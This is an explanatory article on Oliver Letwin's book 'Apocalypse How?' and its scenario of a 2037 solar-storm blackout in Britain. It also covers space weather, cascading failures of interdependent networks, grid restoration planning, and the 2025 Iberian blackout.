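# The 2037 network-collapse scenario in Oliver Letwin's "Apocalypse How?"

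## Who Letwin is, and the argument behind the story

In *Apocalypse How?* (2020), Oliver Letwin, a former British minister, imagines that Britain loses its electricity, internet, phones and satellite signals together at midnight on 31 December 2037. According to Williams (2020) in *Why we are fatally unprepared when crises strike*, a pulse of energy from the Sun brings down the electricity grid in a country that by then has no cash and runs its vehicles on batteries. The political scientist Alistair Clark writes in Newcastle University's *Disaster Management in a Crisis* that the outage lasts five days and leaves many thousands of people dead. The story is about dependence on automated and connected systems, and no AI system causes the disaster in Letwin's first chapter or in the reviewers' accounts of the plot.

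About half of Letwin's book is a story, and in the other half he argues that the story could come true. His argument grew out of his work in government, where he spent around five years looking for weak points in the services that keep the country running.

### The minister for resilience

Letwin, who has also been an academic and an investment banker, was the Conservative MP for West Dorset from 1997 to 2019. In *Witness Statement of Rt Hon Sir Oliver Letwin* (Letwin, 2023), he says he was Minister for Government Policy from May 2010 to July 2016 and was responsible for national resilience from 2011. Resilience here means being ready for civil emergencies, such as floods or power cuts, and able to get through them.

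Resilience was never Letwin's full-time job, nor was it formally part of his post. He ended up with it because he was the minister who dealt with crises as they came up. He spent much of his time holding together the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that governed until 2015. When he gave evidence in person to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the public inquiry into how Britain prepared for and handled the pandemic, he called himself "a jack of all trades, a Mr Fixit" and said that resilience had been entirely new to him when he began.

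Letwin began to learn about national emergencies when fuel-tanker drivers threatened to strike. In COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where British ministers and officials meet to manage such emergencies, he found that the government was not properly prepared to prevent a fuel crisis or cope with one. The Civil Contingencies Act, which gives ministers emergency powers, was little help. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that its powers were for "having an emergency rather than preventing one". He could find someone to organise deliveries to petrol stations only through the army. By his account, this weakened the threat and so prevented the strike.

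If nobody had prepared for a fuel shortage, other services might be just as exposed. Letwin asked the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team for emergency planning, how to carry out a systematic set of reviews. He suggested starting with pandemic influenza, which ranked high for both likelihood and impact on the government's register of national risks. Officials said that the Department of Health was already dealing with it and that a full exercise was planned. They advised him to review critical national infrastructure instead, meaning the power, telecoms and transport systems that other services depend on. He took the advice, and told the Inquiry that he has regretted it ever since.

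Letwin reviewed infrastructure by spending hours questioning the people in charge of telecoms, the grid, the local electricity networks, the ports, the airports and the supply of critical chemicals. He wanted to find out whether the things in their plans physically existed. He gave the Inquiry an example of the kind of gap such questions reveal. A local authority may hold back-up diesel, which works for its vans, but the people who go out to care for residents use petrol. He said that finding the gap was easier than getting petrol into place, which took daily attention that a part-time minister could not give. He concluded that the whole of Britain's critical infrastructure was "wildly under-resilient".

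The reviews covered flooding, cyber-attack, machinery breakdowns at sensitive sites, closed docks, gas shortages, space weather and failure of the National Grid (the network that carries electricity around the country). Space weather is disturbances from the Sun that can damage or disrupt power grids, satellites and radio signals. Letwin later based the book's plot on grid failure and space weather.

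During his last two years in office, Letwin spent much of his time on how public bodies would communicate if the grid failed. In his witness statement he calls this "of the utmost importance", whether the cause was space weather, a cyber-attack or something else. He apparently thought so because handling real emergencies had taught him how much depended on prompt and accurate information from the ground, communication between public bodies, and ministers and officials who worked well together. A grid failure would cut off the information and communication just when ministers most needed them. He counted it as a whole-system emergency, meaning one too wide for a single government department to handle. In 2023 he was still "by no means confident" that Britain had the arrangements to keep people in touch during such an emergency.

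In *Oliver Letwin's Apocalypse*, an interview from the spring of 2020, Letwin told Byrne how the reviews led to the book. He had looked for risks that were grave enough to matter but that a government could still do something about. A meteor that ends all life on Earth is too large to plan for, and an inconvenience in one part of the country is too small to bother with. As the work went on, one risk stood out, the merging of networks into fewer and more closely connected systems, which he calls convergence. He feared that governments with more immediate troubles would let the subject drop, and he thinks the effort did lose momentum once Brexit took over.

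All this makes Letwin well placed to describe how a government prepares, but he is not disinterested. Williams objects that the governments Letwin served in may have left critical networks more exposed, and recalls that in 2013 Letwin welcomed a research partnership between Imperial College London and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Britain later moved to limit. Letwin is also not an engineer, and claims only to have learned which questions to ask about the electricity and telephone systems.

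### The book

Atlantic Books (2019) announced the book as a look "ten years into the future", although Letwin set his disaster more than eighteen years after the announcement. The hardback came out on 5 March 2020, just as Covid-19 was taking hold, and reviewers read it with the pandemic in mind.

The prologue begins the story at midnight, and the nine chapters that follow alternate between analysis and story. The first, "Could it happen?", is analysis, the second, "The Cabinet Office", continues the story, and the last, "The global perspective", is analysis. The paperback, published on 4 March 2021, has a new preface dated October 2020. In it, Letwin urges governments to prepare for events that people may never witness, and to treat them as possibilities instead of dismissing them as fantasies.

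### From separate systems to one network

Letwin answers the question in the title of chapter 1 by arguing that the events of the prologue, or something very like them, will happen at some point unless governments act. He reaches this conclusion by comparing three periods.

Letwin begins in the 1970s. In 1977 commercial mobile phones were six years away and the internet was in its infancy. The post came several times a day, and the telephone and telegraph systems each had their own power supplies. People paid by cheque or with cash from a bank clerk, and banks moved money between themselves by telex, a separate network of linked typing machines. Cars burned petrol or diesel. Staff in public services took their instructions face to face or over walkie-talkies with batteries from a shop. The electricity industry had plenty of fossil-fuel stations capable of a black start, meaning they could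 start without outside power and restart a dead grid. If one of these systems had gone down, Letwin concludes, the rest would probably have been "entirely unaffected".

That claim is too strong for electricity, since a power cut in 1977 also put out the lights and stopped factory machines. His list does support the narrower claim that people could still have telephoned, driven and paid one another while engineers restored the grid.

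Forty years later most of the separation had gone. Mobile phones and the internet had become one system. Telegraph and telex had disappeared, people no longer sent urgent messages by post, and nearly all payments were electronic. Even pacemakers sent data to hospitals over mobile networks. Letwin adds that the old telephone service has disappeared, which is premature, because many British homes still had a conventional copper line in 2020. The changes to the electricity grid matter most to his case. Its operators could no longer keep their own communications entirely isolated from the internet, and as low-carbon generators replaced fossil-fuel stations, most countries lost much of their capacity for a black start, which means restarting the grid after a total shutdown.

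So the internet depends on the electricity grid, which now depends to some degree on the internet. Letwin calls the grid, the internet, mobile phones and satellite positioning a "network of networks" once each depends on the others. Such a network is open to cascading failure, in which the loss of one system disables others that depend on it, which disable others in turn. It is also harder to repair than separate systems, because engineers restarting one part may need another part that has also failed.

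Letwin expects that by the late 2030s, most of the systems that still worked independently of the grid and the internet in 2020 will depend on them. Electric and driverless vehicles, which need the grid, the phone network and the internet to work simultaneously, will be becoming the norm. Sensors will monitor frail people at home. Shops will have stopped taking cash, and government and charities will have followed the private sector online. If the grid and the internet then fail, he writes, life as we know it is likely to close down too, for as long as the repairs take.

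This last step is a forecast, which Letwin supports with trends. When he wrote, more than a fifth of British retail sales were already online, almost ten times the share in 2006, and the health service in England was working out how to commission and pay for digital care. These figures make the direction believable, but they don't show that every independent system will disappear. The severity of the disaster depends on how many do, because a country that had kept some cash and some petrol cars would cope better with a blackout than the one in the story. Letwin partly concedes this, since his prediction holds only "if we have not taken very particular precautions".

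Letwin expects many sensible readers to dismiss all this as hype, and he answers by comparing modern societies with an early-medieval manor. The people of the manor grew their own crops, drew their own water and made most of their own tools and houses. They went to market now and then, but if the road closed for a while, life went on much as before. Letwin does not present the manor as a better place to live, because its people could not call on distant help. Fire, flood, a bad harvest or an armed raid could ruin it, and the Black Death tore through communities like it. Modern societies can send enormous resources to wherever trouble strikes, but they rely on energy, transport and communications networks to do so, and a solar storm or a cyber-attack would take out those same networks.

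Letwin cites the 2008 banking crash as a recent case in which a source of protection became a source of risk. Links between banks on different continents made each bank safer in ordinary times, but when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, those links spread the damage across the financial systems of Europe and North America. Letwin concludes that scale protects people against some risks and magnifies others. The comparison is loose, since bank failures spread through debts and lost confidence, whereas a phone mast fails because it runs out of power. If anything, the difference makes his scenario look worse, because in 2008 governments could still telephone the banks they were rescuing.

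Letwin doubts that anyone in government is dealing with the danger, although other readers will accept that it exists and assume that somebody is. He once had that job himself. Capable people do worry about such things, he says, but ministers attend to whatever is urgent and certain, and a collapse of the networks is neither. He calls it a black swan event, meaning one that people think very unlikely and whose effects would be very large. Shiels, in *Blacked out by a Black Swan event*, uses the term more strictly, for occurrences that are "unexpected and unknowable". Letwin's looser sense suits his purpose better, because grid failure was on the national risk register all along, and a government can prepare for an event it can describe.

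Letwin wants fallback options, which are simpler ways of keeping a service going after the main system has failed, such as battery-powered radios when phones are dead. He told Byrne that a great deal of work goes into protecting networks, and far less into what people would do if the protection failed. According to Clark's review, Letwin would keep walkie-talkies, analogue phone lines, and details of critical infrastructure that people can read without a computer.

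## What causes the failure, and could it happen?

The disaster in the story begins on the Sun, but the characters do not know that at first. Bill Donoghue, the official on duty at the Bank of England, knows only that the lights have gone out, his phone has no signal and his internet connection has dropped. When Letwin turns to argument in *Could it happen?*, the book's first chapter, he refers only to "a particular event" that affects the electricity grid and certain satellites. Williams identifies the event as a solar electromagnetic pulse.

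The name can cause confusion with the pulse from a nuclear weapon, which works differently. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere gives off a burst of radio energy that lasts less than a millionth of a second and can burn out electronic circuits directly. A much slower disturbance follows, which drives currents through long power lines. A solar storm produces only the slow disturbance, which can last for days. Almost every phone and laptop in Britain would survive a solar storm, but they would be useless until power returned to the masts, routers and sockets they need.

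### From the Sun to the grid

A storm of this kind starts with a coronal mass ejection, an eruption that throws a cloud of charged material off the Sun. In the largest storm on record, in September 1859, the Sun threw out about a trillion kilograms of material at about 3,000 kilometres a second, according to Dale's *What if a solar super-storm hit?* (2014). When such a cloud reaches Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and a changing magnetic field creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, including the ground.

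*Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) sets out what Britain's expert group on space weather thinks the country should plan for. In its worst case, the magnetic field over Britain would change by 5,000 nanotesla in one minute, about a tenth of its normal strength of around 50,000 nanotesla. The voltage in the ground could then exceed 20 volts per kilometre in places.

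Twenty volts is harmless over one kilometre, but the voltage adds up along a power line hundreds of kilometres long. The resulting current enters and leaves the grid through the earth connections of transformers, the machines that raise and lower voltage. Engineers build transformers for a current that reverses direction a hundred times a second. The storm's current is almost steady by comparison, and it magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction until the core cannot be magnetised any further. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding parts, which heat up, and the insulation can burn.

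A grid can also fail with its transformers intact. The same currents make the voltage sag and fluctuate, and automatic safety systems switch equipment off to protect it. Recovery is then much faster, because engineers can switch the equipment back on in hours. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that replacing a transformer takes one to two months if there is a spare elsewhere in the UK, and it takes much longer if someone has to build one.

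Southern England is exposed despite its distance from the Arctic, because in a severe storm the auroral currents in the upper atmosphere move south and strengthen as they go. One of the most exposed routes in Britain is the 500 kilometres of grid between Norwich and western Cornwall. The most intense bursts last only one to five minutes, but each can affect an area a few hundred kilometres across, enough to cover much of the country.

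The storm harms satellites in a different way. Charged particles penetrate their electronics, trigger false signals, and can age solar panels by several years in a few days. The storm also disturbs the upper atmosphere, which navigation signals have to pass through. In *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026), the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, expects those signals to disappear at times and to be present but unreliable at others. Little is known about how transport would cope with that. A real storm would probably disrupt satellite services in more complicated ways than Letwin's scenario, in which the satellites simply stop working.

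His timing is also neat. Hapgood and colleagues think different systems could fail together, in sequence or in no predictable order, so the grid and the satellites could go down at the same moment. But the Met Office can warn of a magnetic storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, so forecasters would probably have known for most of a day that one was coming, although they can judge its strength only about half an hour before it arrives. They would know less if their instruments failed. Britain has no space weather satellites of its own, and some of the foreign ones it relies on are past their expected lifespan.

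### What past storms did

The Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, did little harm because there was little for it to damage beyond about 200,000 kilometres of telegraph line. Operators reported electric shocks and small fires, and people saw auroras in the tropics. In July 2012 a storm of comparable size crossed Earth's orbit but missed the planet by the distance Earth travels in a week, roughly 18 million kilometres, according to *How a blackout could put Britain four meals away from anarchy* (Blakely, 2023).

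The storm of March 1989 hit Earth and brought down the grid in Quebec, Canada, leaving six million people without electricity for nine hours. Dale puts it at about a third of the strength of the Carrington event, which would make Quebec a poor guide to what the larger storm could do. But that ratio fits a 2003 estimate of the Carrington event, which later work has cut by 40 to 50%. On the newer figures in Hapgood and colleagues' summary, the 1989 storm was well over half as strong as the Carrington event, at least by the usual measure of how far a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator.

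Britain went through the same storm without a national blackout, but neither that storm nor the one in May 2024 tested the country against the worst case. In the first, the fastest change recorded in Britain was 1,100 nanotesla a minute, less than a quarter of the planning figure. The 2024 storm, the largest since 2003, did no damage to the British grid, but it only just reached the top category on the international scale.

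Hapgood and colleagues cite a likelihood of 3 to 12% per decade for a storm on the Carrington scale. That implies a chance of roughly 5 to 20% between the publication of Letwin's book in March 2020 and the last night of 2037. The government's figure is higher, at 5 to 25% within five years, although it is one of the broad bands that officials use to sort risks of every kind. By either estimate, the storm itself is hardly a black swan event, even in Letwin's loose sense, but its effect on the grid is uncertain.

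### Would the whole country lose power?

British officials do not expect a collapse like the one in Letwin's scenario. In the worst case they plan for, according to the National Audit Office, some areas would lose power for up to a day because equipment had switched itself off, and others for months because a transformer had failed. In 2023 a spokesman for the grid operator was more optimistic, telling Blakely that engineers could restore the affected areas "within a few hours at most".

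Other experts are much gloomier. Ilan Kelman, a professor of disasters and health at University College London, said that if the 2012 storm had hit Earth head on, "we would still be recovering today". Dale expected a Carrington-scale storm to cause outages lasting months or years across most of the developed world, and pointed out that the storm of October 2003 had destroyed a dozen transformers in South Africa.

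For Britain the official view looks better supported. National Grid has required new transformers to withstand these currents since 2003, and the operator now holds more spares. The National Audit Office reports the first findings of a recent reassessment, which suggest that the direct risk to some parts of the electricity system is lower than experts had thought. The reassessment also found that the system is becoming more vulnerable to failures of telecoms and data services. This second finding is close to Letwin's worry because it concerns the links between networks.

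The experts expect local damage but do not rule out worse. Hapgood and colleagues list a cascading failure of the national transmission network among the possible effects of a severe storm. The auditors found that the government does not yet understand the knock-on effects well.

Letwin's plot depends on this less likely outcome. If the storm had burnt out transformers across the country, nobody could have replaced them within the story's five days. So the grid must have collapsed mainly because its safety systems switched it off, with most of the equipment undamaged.

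Britain has never had a national blackout, but the UK government's latest National Risk Register, published on 14 July 2026, lists one as a risk in its own right, separate from space weather. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the likelihood as low and the impact as catastrophic, and warns of a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport.

### Other ways to lose the grid

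Letwin calls the story a parable, one of many that could have made the same point, so his case does not depend on a solar event. In *Could it happen?* he says that many kinds of event could break networks this fragile. His evidence is the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, which he attributes to Russia.

According to Williams, those attacks left large areas of the country in darkness for hours at a time. The first lasted about six hours. Edward Oughton of George Mason University later modelled a similar attack on London and calculated that up to 1.45 million people would have lost power at home. The attacks prove that someone can cut off a grid deliberately, but they affected only part of one country for part of a day, so they are weak evidence for a national outage of five days. However, experts who spoke to Blakely thought the attackers had held back and could have done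 more harm. AI can also now automate the launching of cyberattacks, which the UK government expects to make them faster and to let less skilled attackers attempt them.

The 2025 grid collapse in Spain and Portugal better supports Letwin's point, because it resulted from a cascade of voltage problems in which solar activity played no part.

### Why the phones and the internet go too

Once the grid is down, the cause makes little difference to communications. A traditional copper telephone line carries electricity from the exchange, which has back-up power, so a simple corded phone keeps working in a power cut. But an internet call depends on a router that runs on mains electricity, so the call ends when the router loses power.

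Britain's old copper telephone network closes on 31 January 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Openreach warns over remaining legacy connections* (2026). Jackson (2026) reported in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* that about a million lines had yet to move at the end of October. Letwin was nearly seven years early when he wrote that the old telephone service had gone, but it will have been gone for almost eleven years by the night of the disaster he imagines.

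The telecoms regulator, Ofcom (2025), requires companies to offer a free backup, such as a battery, to customers who depend on a landline for emergency calls. The protection is limited, since the backup has to last only an hour, though the larger companies have promised to exceed that minimum. Customers who don't depend on a landline are likely to use a mobile.

Mobile masts also run on mains electricity. Ofcom estimates that about 20% of sites have back-up power for at least an hour and 5% for at least six hours, according to ISPreview, a news site that covers British internet providers. Most masts would therefore stop working within an hour of a blackout, and nearly all of them within six. Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience technical report CFI update* repeats an earlier, rough estimate that an hour of back-up on all four mobile networks would cost between £0.9 billion and £1.8 billion,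 though this would cover only the first hour of a five-day outage.

Even without the satellite failure, a power grid failure would cut off most of the country's communications by morning. Letwin's scenario mainly adds speed, along with the loss of satellite positioning and timing.

### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity from outside before they can generate any, so restarting the grid, known as a black start, begins with the few that do not. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft plan from the public body that operates Britain's electricity system, describes how this would work.

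The operator pays certain power stations to be able to start without power from the grid. Each would energise a nearby part of the network, forming a "power island". Local network companies would then reconnect customers to the island one block at a time. This step is delicate because generation and demand have to match continuously, and a block that draws more or less power than expected can shut down the whole island again. Other stations would join as the island grew, and engineers would link the islands into regions and the regions into a national grid.

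Much of the delay comes from waiting between blocks. NESO wants every company to connect one every ten minutes, and calculates that this would improve restoration times by about a third. In its model, one block in twenty fails to connect properly. If companies could cut that to one in a hundred, the country would get most of its power back about a quarter sooner. But engineers would have to guess the size of the blocks, because nobody has much idea how much electricity people would use straight after a national blackout. Repairs would also be harder because engineers need to talk to one another throughout, and NESO warns that mobiles and landlines may work for only a short time.

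Britain now has a legal target for restoring electricity after a network collapse. Ministers announced it in the UK government's *Introducing a new ‘Electricity System Restoration Standard’* (2021), a year after Letwin's book came out. By 31 December 2026, the electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

The outage in Letwin's story also lasts five days, which is realistic and, if anything, restrained. In 2023 the Cabinet Office still estimated that full restoration would take at least that long. Under the new standard, though, more than half of demand should be back after the first day, so the country would suffer far less than in a total blackout lasting until the fifth. Nobody can be sure that Britain would meet the standard, because it has never had to restart its whole grid. Spain and Portugal took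 between 12 and 16 hours to restore power in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, but Spain could draw on electricity from France and Morocco.

By 2037 NESO will have to do the job with different machines. Both it and Letwin expect fossil-fuel stations to dwindle or disappear. NESO plans to rely more on small local generators, but many of these cannot yet withstand a shutdown and lack robust communications. It is also studying whether batteries could help, including those in parked electric cars. In Letwin's scenario, electric cars appear only as something that stops working when the grid fails.

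## How the failure spreads through the country

In the story, the first person to notice the blackout may be Aameen Patel, a traffic controller at the Swindon headquarters of Highways England, the company that ran England's main roads when the book came out. He arrives at 23:45 for a midnight shift, switches on his screen and it goes blank. His colleagues are dozing or drinking coffee in the lounge. He would normally report the fault by video call, but that needs the screen, and when he tries to ring the IT department, his phone has no signal.

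Patel's phone has its own battery and could serve as a fallback, but it needs the mobile network, which has gone down at the same moment as his screen. In the 1970s he could have used a landline with a separate power supply. A battery-powered radio would work in 2037, but only if the IT department had one too and somebody there had switched it on. One organisation cannot provide many of the fallbacks missing from the story by itself, because they work only if the people at the other end have kept them as well.

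### Roads

The failure reaches drivers almost at once. According to Byrne, one of the main characters cannot take his car onto the M4, the motorway from London to south Wales. Cars have to register before joining the motorway, and the registration system needs a satellite feed. A car that tries to join without registering slows down until it stops. He also cannot look up another way home, because satellite navigation has failed.

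The motorway rule is presumably a safety feature, meant to keep unregistered cars away from automated traffic. If so, the car is like the grid when its protective switches trip, because both shut down to avoid an accident and so take away something that other people need. The designers could easily have provided a fallback by letting drivers override the system in an emergency. Road signs and a paper map would replace the navigation, at least for people who still knew how to use them.

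Charging is a slower problem. A driver who had plugged in an electric car that evening could still make several short journeys after midnight, but nobody can recharge from a dead grid, so the country has fewer working vehicles each day. Byrne writes that all cars are electric by the time of the story, which goes further than Letwin's own forecast in chapter 1. Any petrol cars still on the road would be a useful but limited reserve, since petrol pumps also run on electricity. Generators at a few depots could keep ambulances and carers' cars moving if installed beforehand.

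Letwin saw a similar weakness in real life. In June 2021 he told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) that officials had written a strategy for protecting navigation and timing systems, which deliveries, transport and finance depend on. He understood that ministries were having "an almighty row" over it because none of them wanted to be responsible for it or pay for it. He had left office by then and was speaking at second hand, but his explanation is plausible, because when a system serves every department, each can easily leave it to the others.

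### Money

Bill Donoghue, the Bank of England's duty officer, is filling in online time sheets when his lights go out. The network failure also leaves people with no way to pay for anything, because Britain no longer uses cash. Williams reports that financial markets halt and people struggle to buy food.

Food matters far more than the financial markets, and the calendar widens the difference. Letwin sets the prologue on a Thursday before a public holiday and a weekend, so a five-day outage would cost London's markets only the Monday and Tuesday, while people would need to eat on all five days.

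The government could not bring back cash, the obvious fallback, in the middle of the crisis. Somebody would have to find the notes and move them around the country in vehicles that were running out of charge. The shops receiving them would have no change and perhaps no tills that opened. Cash helps in a blackout only if people already carry it and shops already take it, so a country has to decide to keep cash years before an emergency. Credit is the next best option. A village shopkeeper could write down what each customer owed, but a supermarket serving thousands of strangers would find that much harder.

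### Food and medicine

Newcastle University's reviewer, Clark, highlights Letwin's phrase "hidden public services", which refers to private businesses, such as pharmacies and those in the food supply chain, that the public relies on as heavily as on the health service or the police. Governments tend to overlook these businesses because they do not run them. Letwin also includes airlines and other transport companies that can bring people home when a crisis strands them abroad.

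As a minister, Letwin had dealt with passengers stranded across the Channel and further afield by a collapsing airline. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Department for Transport knew what to do and needed no great cross-government effort. But at the time the department could telephone other airlines, and those airlines could fly. In a national blackout, it might be unable to find out who was stranded.

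The reviews say that people in the book have trouble buying food, but they do not explain how the shortage develops. Byrne's own explanation is that suppliers cannot contact supermarkets and card-only shops have no electricity to take payments. He expects serious public disorder to follow. The publisher, Atlantic Books, also said that "law and order would disintegrate". Letwin told Byrne that he had chosen not to dwell on this side of the disaster, so the disorder features more in Byrne's interview and the publicity than in the story.

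Byrne's mechanism is nonetheless likely. A supermarket could have food on its shelves and still be unable to sell it or order more. A pharmacist would have a similar but harder problem. Public services in the story keep their records in the cloud, on distant computers that staff reach over the internet. If prescriptions are among those records, the pharmacist has the medicine but cannot check who should receive it. A printed list of regular patients would help, and so would a rule, agreed in advance, on what pharmacists may hand out without a prescription.

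The government's response to Covid-19 partly supports the idea that these services are hidden. Clark observes that in 2020 ministers seemed to grasp the food suppliers' difficulties only after widespread reports of shortages in supermarkets. News broadcasts stop in Letwin's blackout, so ministers would lose this source of information.

### Care at home

Most of the harm in the story falls on frail people who live alone and need someone to keep them warm and fed. Letwin told Byrne that he had "pictured a rather cold spell", in which a few days without help become dangerous. To help someone, a council has to know where they live, get a carer to the door and be able to talk to both the person and the carer. The blackout stops the council from doing all of this and, at the same time, cuts off the lights and heating in the person's home.

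Councils first lose access to the addresses of the vulnerable people they are responsible for. According to Clark, councils in the book cannot locate these people because they hold the details only on computers and in the cloud. This is the cheapest gap in the story to close, since a council could print the list every month and lock it in a cupboard. Some entries would be out of date, and a paper list of frail people living alone would need careful guarding, but most of the addresses would be right.

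Carers would also need somewhere to collect the list of the day's visits. In *Could it happen?* Letwin points out that many people in public services no longer have a permanent office and receive their instructions electronically, even during emergencies. A carer whose phone doesn't work therefore has no obvious place to go. The remedy is to agree beforehand on a building where staff will meet if the networks fail.

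The home sensors that Letwin foresees normally let a few carers look after many homes, because a carer needs to visit only when something is wrong. When every sensor stops transmitting at once, the council cannot tell which homes need help and has too few staff to visit them all. Neighbours could make some of the visits if they knew whom to check on.

The carers then have to travel. Letwin told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that councils had diesel while care workers drove petrol cars, which is a smaller, present-day version of this problem. If asked, such a council would have said it had back-up fuel. The mismatch becomes clear only when someone asks which vehicle will go to which house and what it runs on. If care workers drove electric cars, the council could use its diesel to charge them, but it would also need a generator.

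Letwin told the Inquiry that officials should start planning from the effects of an emergency rather than its cause, because the effects determine who is vulnerable. Some emergencies may put old people most at risk, and others young people. A council that had planned carefully for a pandemic might therefore have a good list of people with weak lungs but none of those who depend on electric heating.

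### Hospitals and emergency crews

Hospitals are better protected than homes because most have generators. Byrne says their weakness is communication. As public bodies replace old equipment, hardly any outside the armed forces will still have walkie-talkies. A hospital could then keep its wards lit but have no way to ask for blood, staff or fuel. By Clark's account, the hospitals in the book fill up and emergency crews cannot communicate with one another. Williams goes further and describes the emergency services as immobilised.

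With the networks down, a patient's first difficulty would be telling anyone they are ill. Even if an ambulance had a full battery, nobody could call it. Crews would have to wait at known places, such as fire stations, and people would have to come to them.

Walkie-talkies work well inside a hospital or across a few streets, but England's ambulance services cover whole regions. Letwin told the Inquiry that this already makes county emergency plans awkward, because the people who plan for a county do not control its ambulances. Co-ordinating several counties without phones would take longer-range radio, and every service would have to practise with it. Clark writes that the authorities in the story had dropped their back-up equipment because it was expensive and the main networks seemed safe. Each decision may have looked sensible at the time, since an old radio network is poor value in any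 year when nothing goes wrong.

### Government

Ministers and officials gather in COBR. The characters include Harold Stuart, the defence secretary, and Jan Sikorski, a deputy director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which had guided Letwin's own reviews. They have to make what Clark calls "unenviable choices" with very little information. According to Shiels, they try to judge how far society has collapsed "with no means of doing so". One character senses that describing the disaster may replace acting on it.

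That fear is believable, because people who lack facts can easily spend a meeting asking for them, and in a blackout each answer might take hours to arrive. Clark finds the COBR scenes convincing, and they draw on meetings that Letwin attended.

Letwin's evidence to the Inquiry also shows how much real crisis meetings depend on the networks. When COBR dealt with floods, Ebola and fuel shortages, senior figures from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish governments usually joined by video. Everyday government also relied on phones. Letwin and Jeremy Heywood, then the head of the civil service, met for about an hour each day to go through what had not been done. Then Letwin rang the ministers and Heywood rang the senior officials in their departments. Without phones, both men would have needed messengers, and their decisions would have reached only the parts of London within walking or cycling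 distance.

A useful fallback that needs no equipment is for local leaders to know in advance what they can do without permission. Gus O'Donnell, another former head of the civil service, told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that in a crisis he most wanted to know who was in charge. In a blackout, people in every town would have the same question. A council leader or hospital manager who already knew their powers could start work while COBR was still trying to find out what had happened.

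The army is the exception, because its units can still talk to one another. But Byrne explains that they cannot talk to the hospitals and councils, so they do not know where to send help. Letwin told the Lords committee that the army has this advantage because the Ministry of Defence, unlike the rest of government, plans seriously for events that have not happened. Baroness Symons, a former defence minister on the committee, was less impressed. She recalled that the ministry had been completely unprepared for the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in farm animals and had regarded it as none of its business.

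The two accounts are compatible, because an army can be ready for war and still have no plan for working with a hospital. The army might work around the radio problem by posting a soldier with a radio at each major hospital and council office. This would take time to organise during a blackout, but very little time if the army and the councils had rehearsed it.

### How the story ends

Clark writes that the many thousands who die over the five days are often vulnerable and elderly. Donoghue faces personal as well as professional difficulties. Williams complains that the death of one of the central characters takes only four paragraphs, a pace he finds jarring. He also notes that Letwin softens the ending by claiming that Britain is better prepared than most countries for the aftermath of a network failure.

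Neither reviewer explains how Letwin arrived at the number of deaths, so it is best read as part of the fiction. The number depends heavily on his choices, above all the cold weather and the length of the outage. The same blackout in June would probably kill far fewer people.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The nearest real test came on 28 April 2025, when the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Shiels was caught up in the blackout and later drew on the experience in his review of Letwin's book. Power returned within a day, but until then cash machines didn't work, shops closed, television and mobile phones were unavailable, and there were no street lights after dark.

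This bears out the first steps of the cascade, since a failure that began in the electricity system cut off payments, shopping and communications across Spain and Portugal within a day, without any loss of satellites. Cash was a limited fallback because people could not withdraw more once the cash machines had stopped. Those who already had notes and coins could pay wherever a shop stayed open, which nobody in Letwin's cashless Britain could do.

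The blackout was a much weaker test of the story's account of transport. Most cars in Spain and Portugal ran on petrol or diesel, satellite navigation still worked, and no motorway turned drivers away because there was no signal. The fire at an electricity substation that cut power to Heathrow airport in March 2025 is an even narrower case. Shiels notes that it affected flights all over the world, but the disruption spread through airline schedules, and Britain's other networks kept running.

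The Iberian blackout also lacked the conditions that kill people in the book. It came in spring, and the power returned before most homes could run short of food or people who rely on carers could miss several visits. Shiels writes that the authorities then dealt with the administrative and financial mess. He believes that a longer failure could threaten the legitimacy of the state, but he is projecting from a single day. His account gives no death figures and does not cover care at home, so it is not enough to establish whether five days would be as deadly as Letwin imagines. The danger would increase disproportionately as an outage went on, because food, medicine and charged batteries can carry people through the first day and then start to run out together.

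## Why Letwin told it as a story

Letwin could have made his case in an official report, but he had a low opinion of them. As a minister he received every document the government meant to publish, and he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he graded them with green, yellow and red tags. About a third were short and clear, a third were not very good, and the rest were "totally catastrophic". Emergency planning guidance had the same problem. The Inquiry's lead counsel, Keith, listed the guidance a local planning group would need to know, including one document that ran to 591 pages.

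Letwin wanted to reach people who would never open such a document. He told Byrne that he hoped to persuade the media and the general public, and eventually politicians and governments. In *Could it happen?* he calls the story "a modern-day parable", one of many he could have told, and asks readers to look past the plot to its message.

### Five reasons for delay

Letwin thinks governments neglect distant dangers because of five habits of mind. He calls these doctrines, although nobody in government writes them down or admits to them.

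Under the doctrine of "the more pressing question", whatever is urgent today comes first. A minister's office exists to clear away anything that is not a priority, so a danger that almost certainly won't arrive tomorrow is postponed, then postponed again when new urgent matters come up. According to Letwin, Brexit displaced the work on fallback options in this way.

"The reality of certainty" is the preference for problems that people can see over problems they have to imagine. In his witness statement, Letwin writes, "The wasp in the room attracts more attention than the Lion outside." Gas storage is a likely example, because the cost of storing gas is certain, while the shortage it guards against may never come. Letwin thought Britain held too little gas when he was in office, and he was distressed to find that reserves fell significantly after he left.

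Letwin considers "the invisible benefit" in many ways the most powerful obstacle. When a government prevents a disaster, most people never learn that there was one to prevent, so nobody thanks the ministers responsible. He gave the Inquiry the example of an emergency stockpile that has sat unused for 15 years. The press and Parliament's spending watchdogs are likely to call it a waste, whether it cost £50 or £50 billion.

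A precaution can also fail, and the public then blames whoever tried to help. Letwin calls this "the unknown consequence", and something like it happened to him, since he faced more questions than a minister who had never taken an interest in resilience would have. The Department of Health was responsible for pandemic flu, but Keith pressed Letwin on why he had not examined it himself, and reminded him that he had been the minister for resilience.

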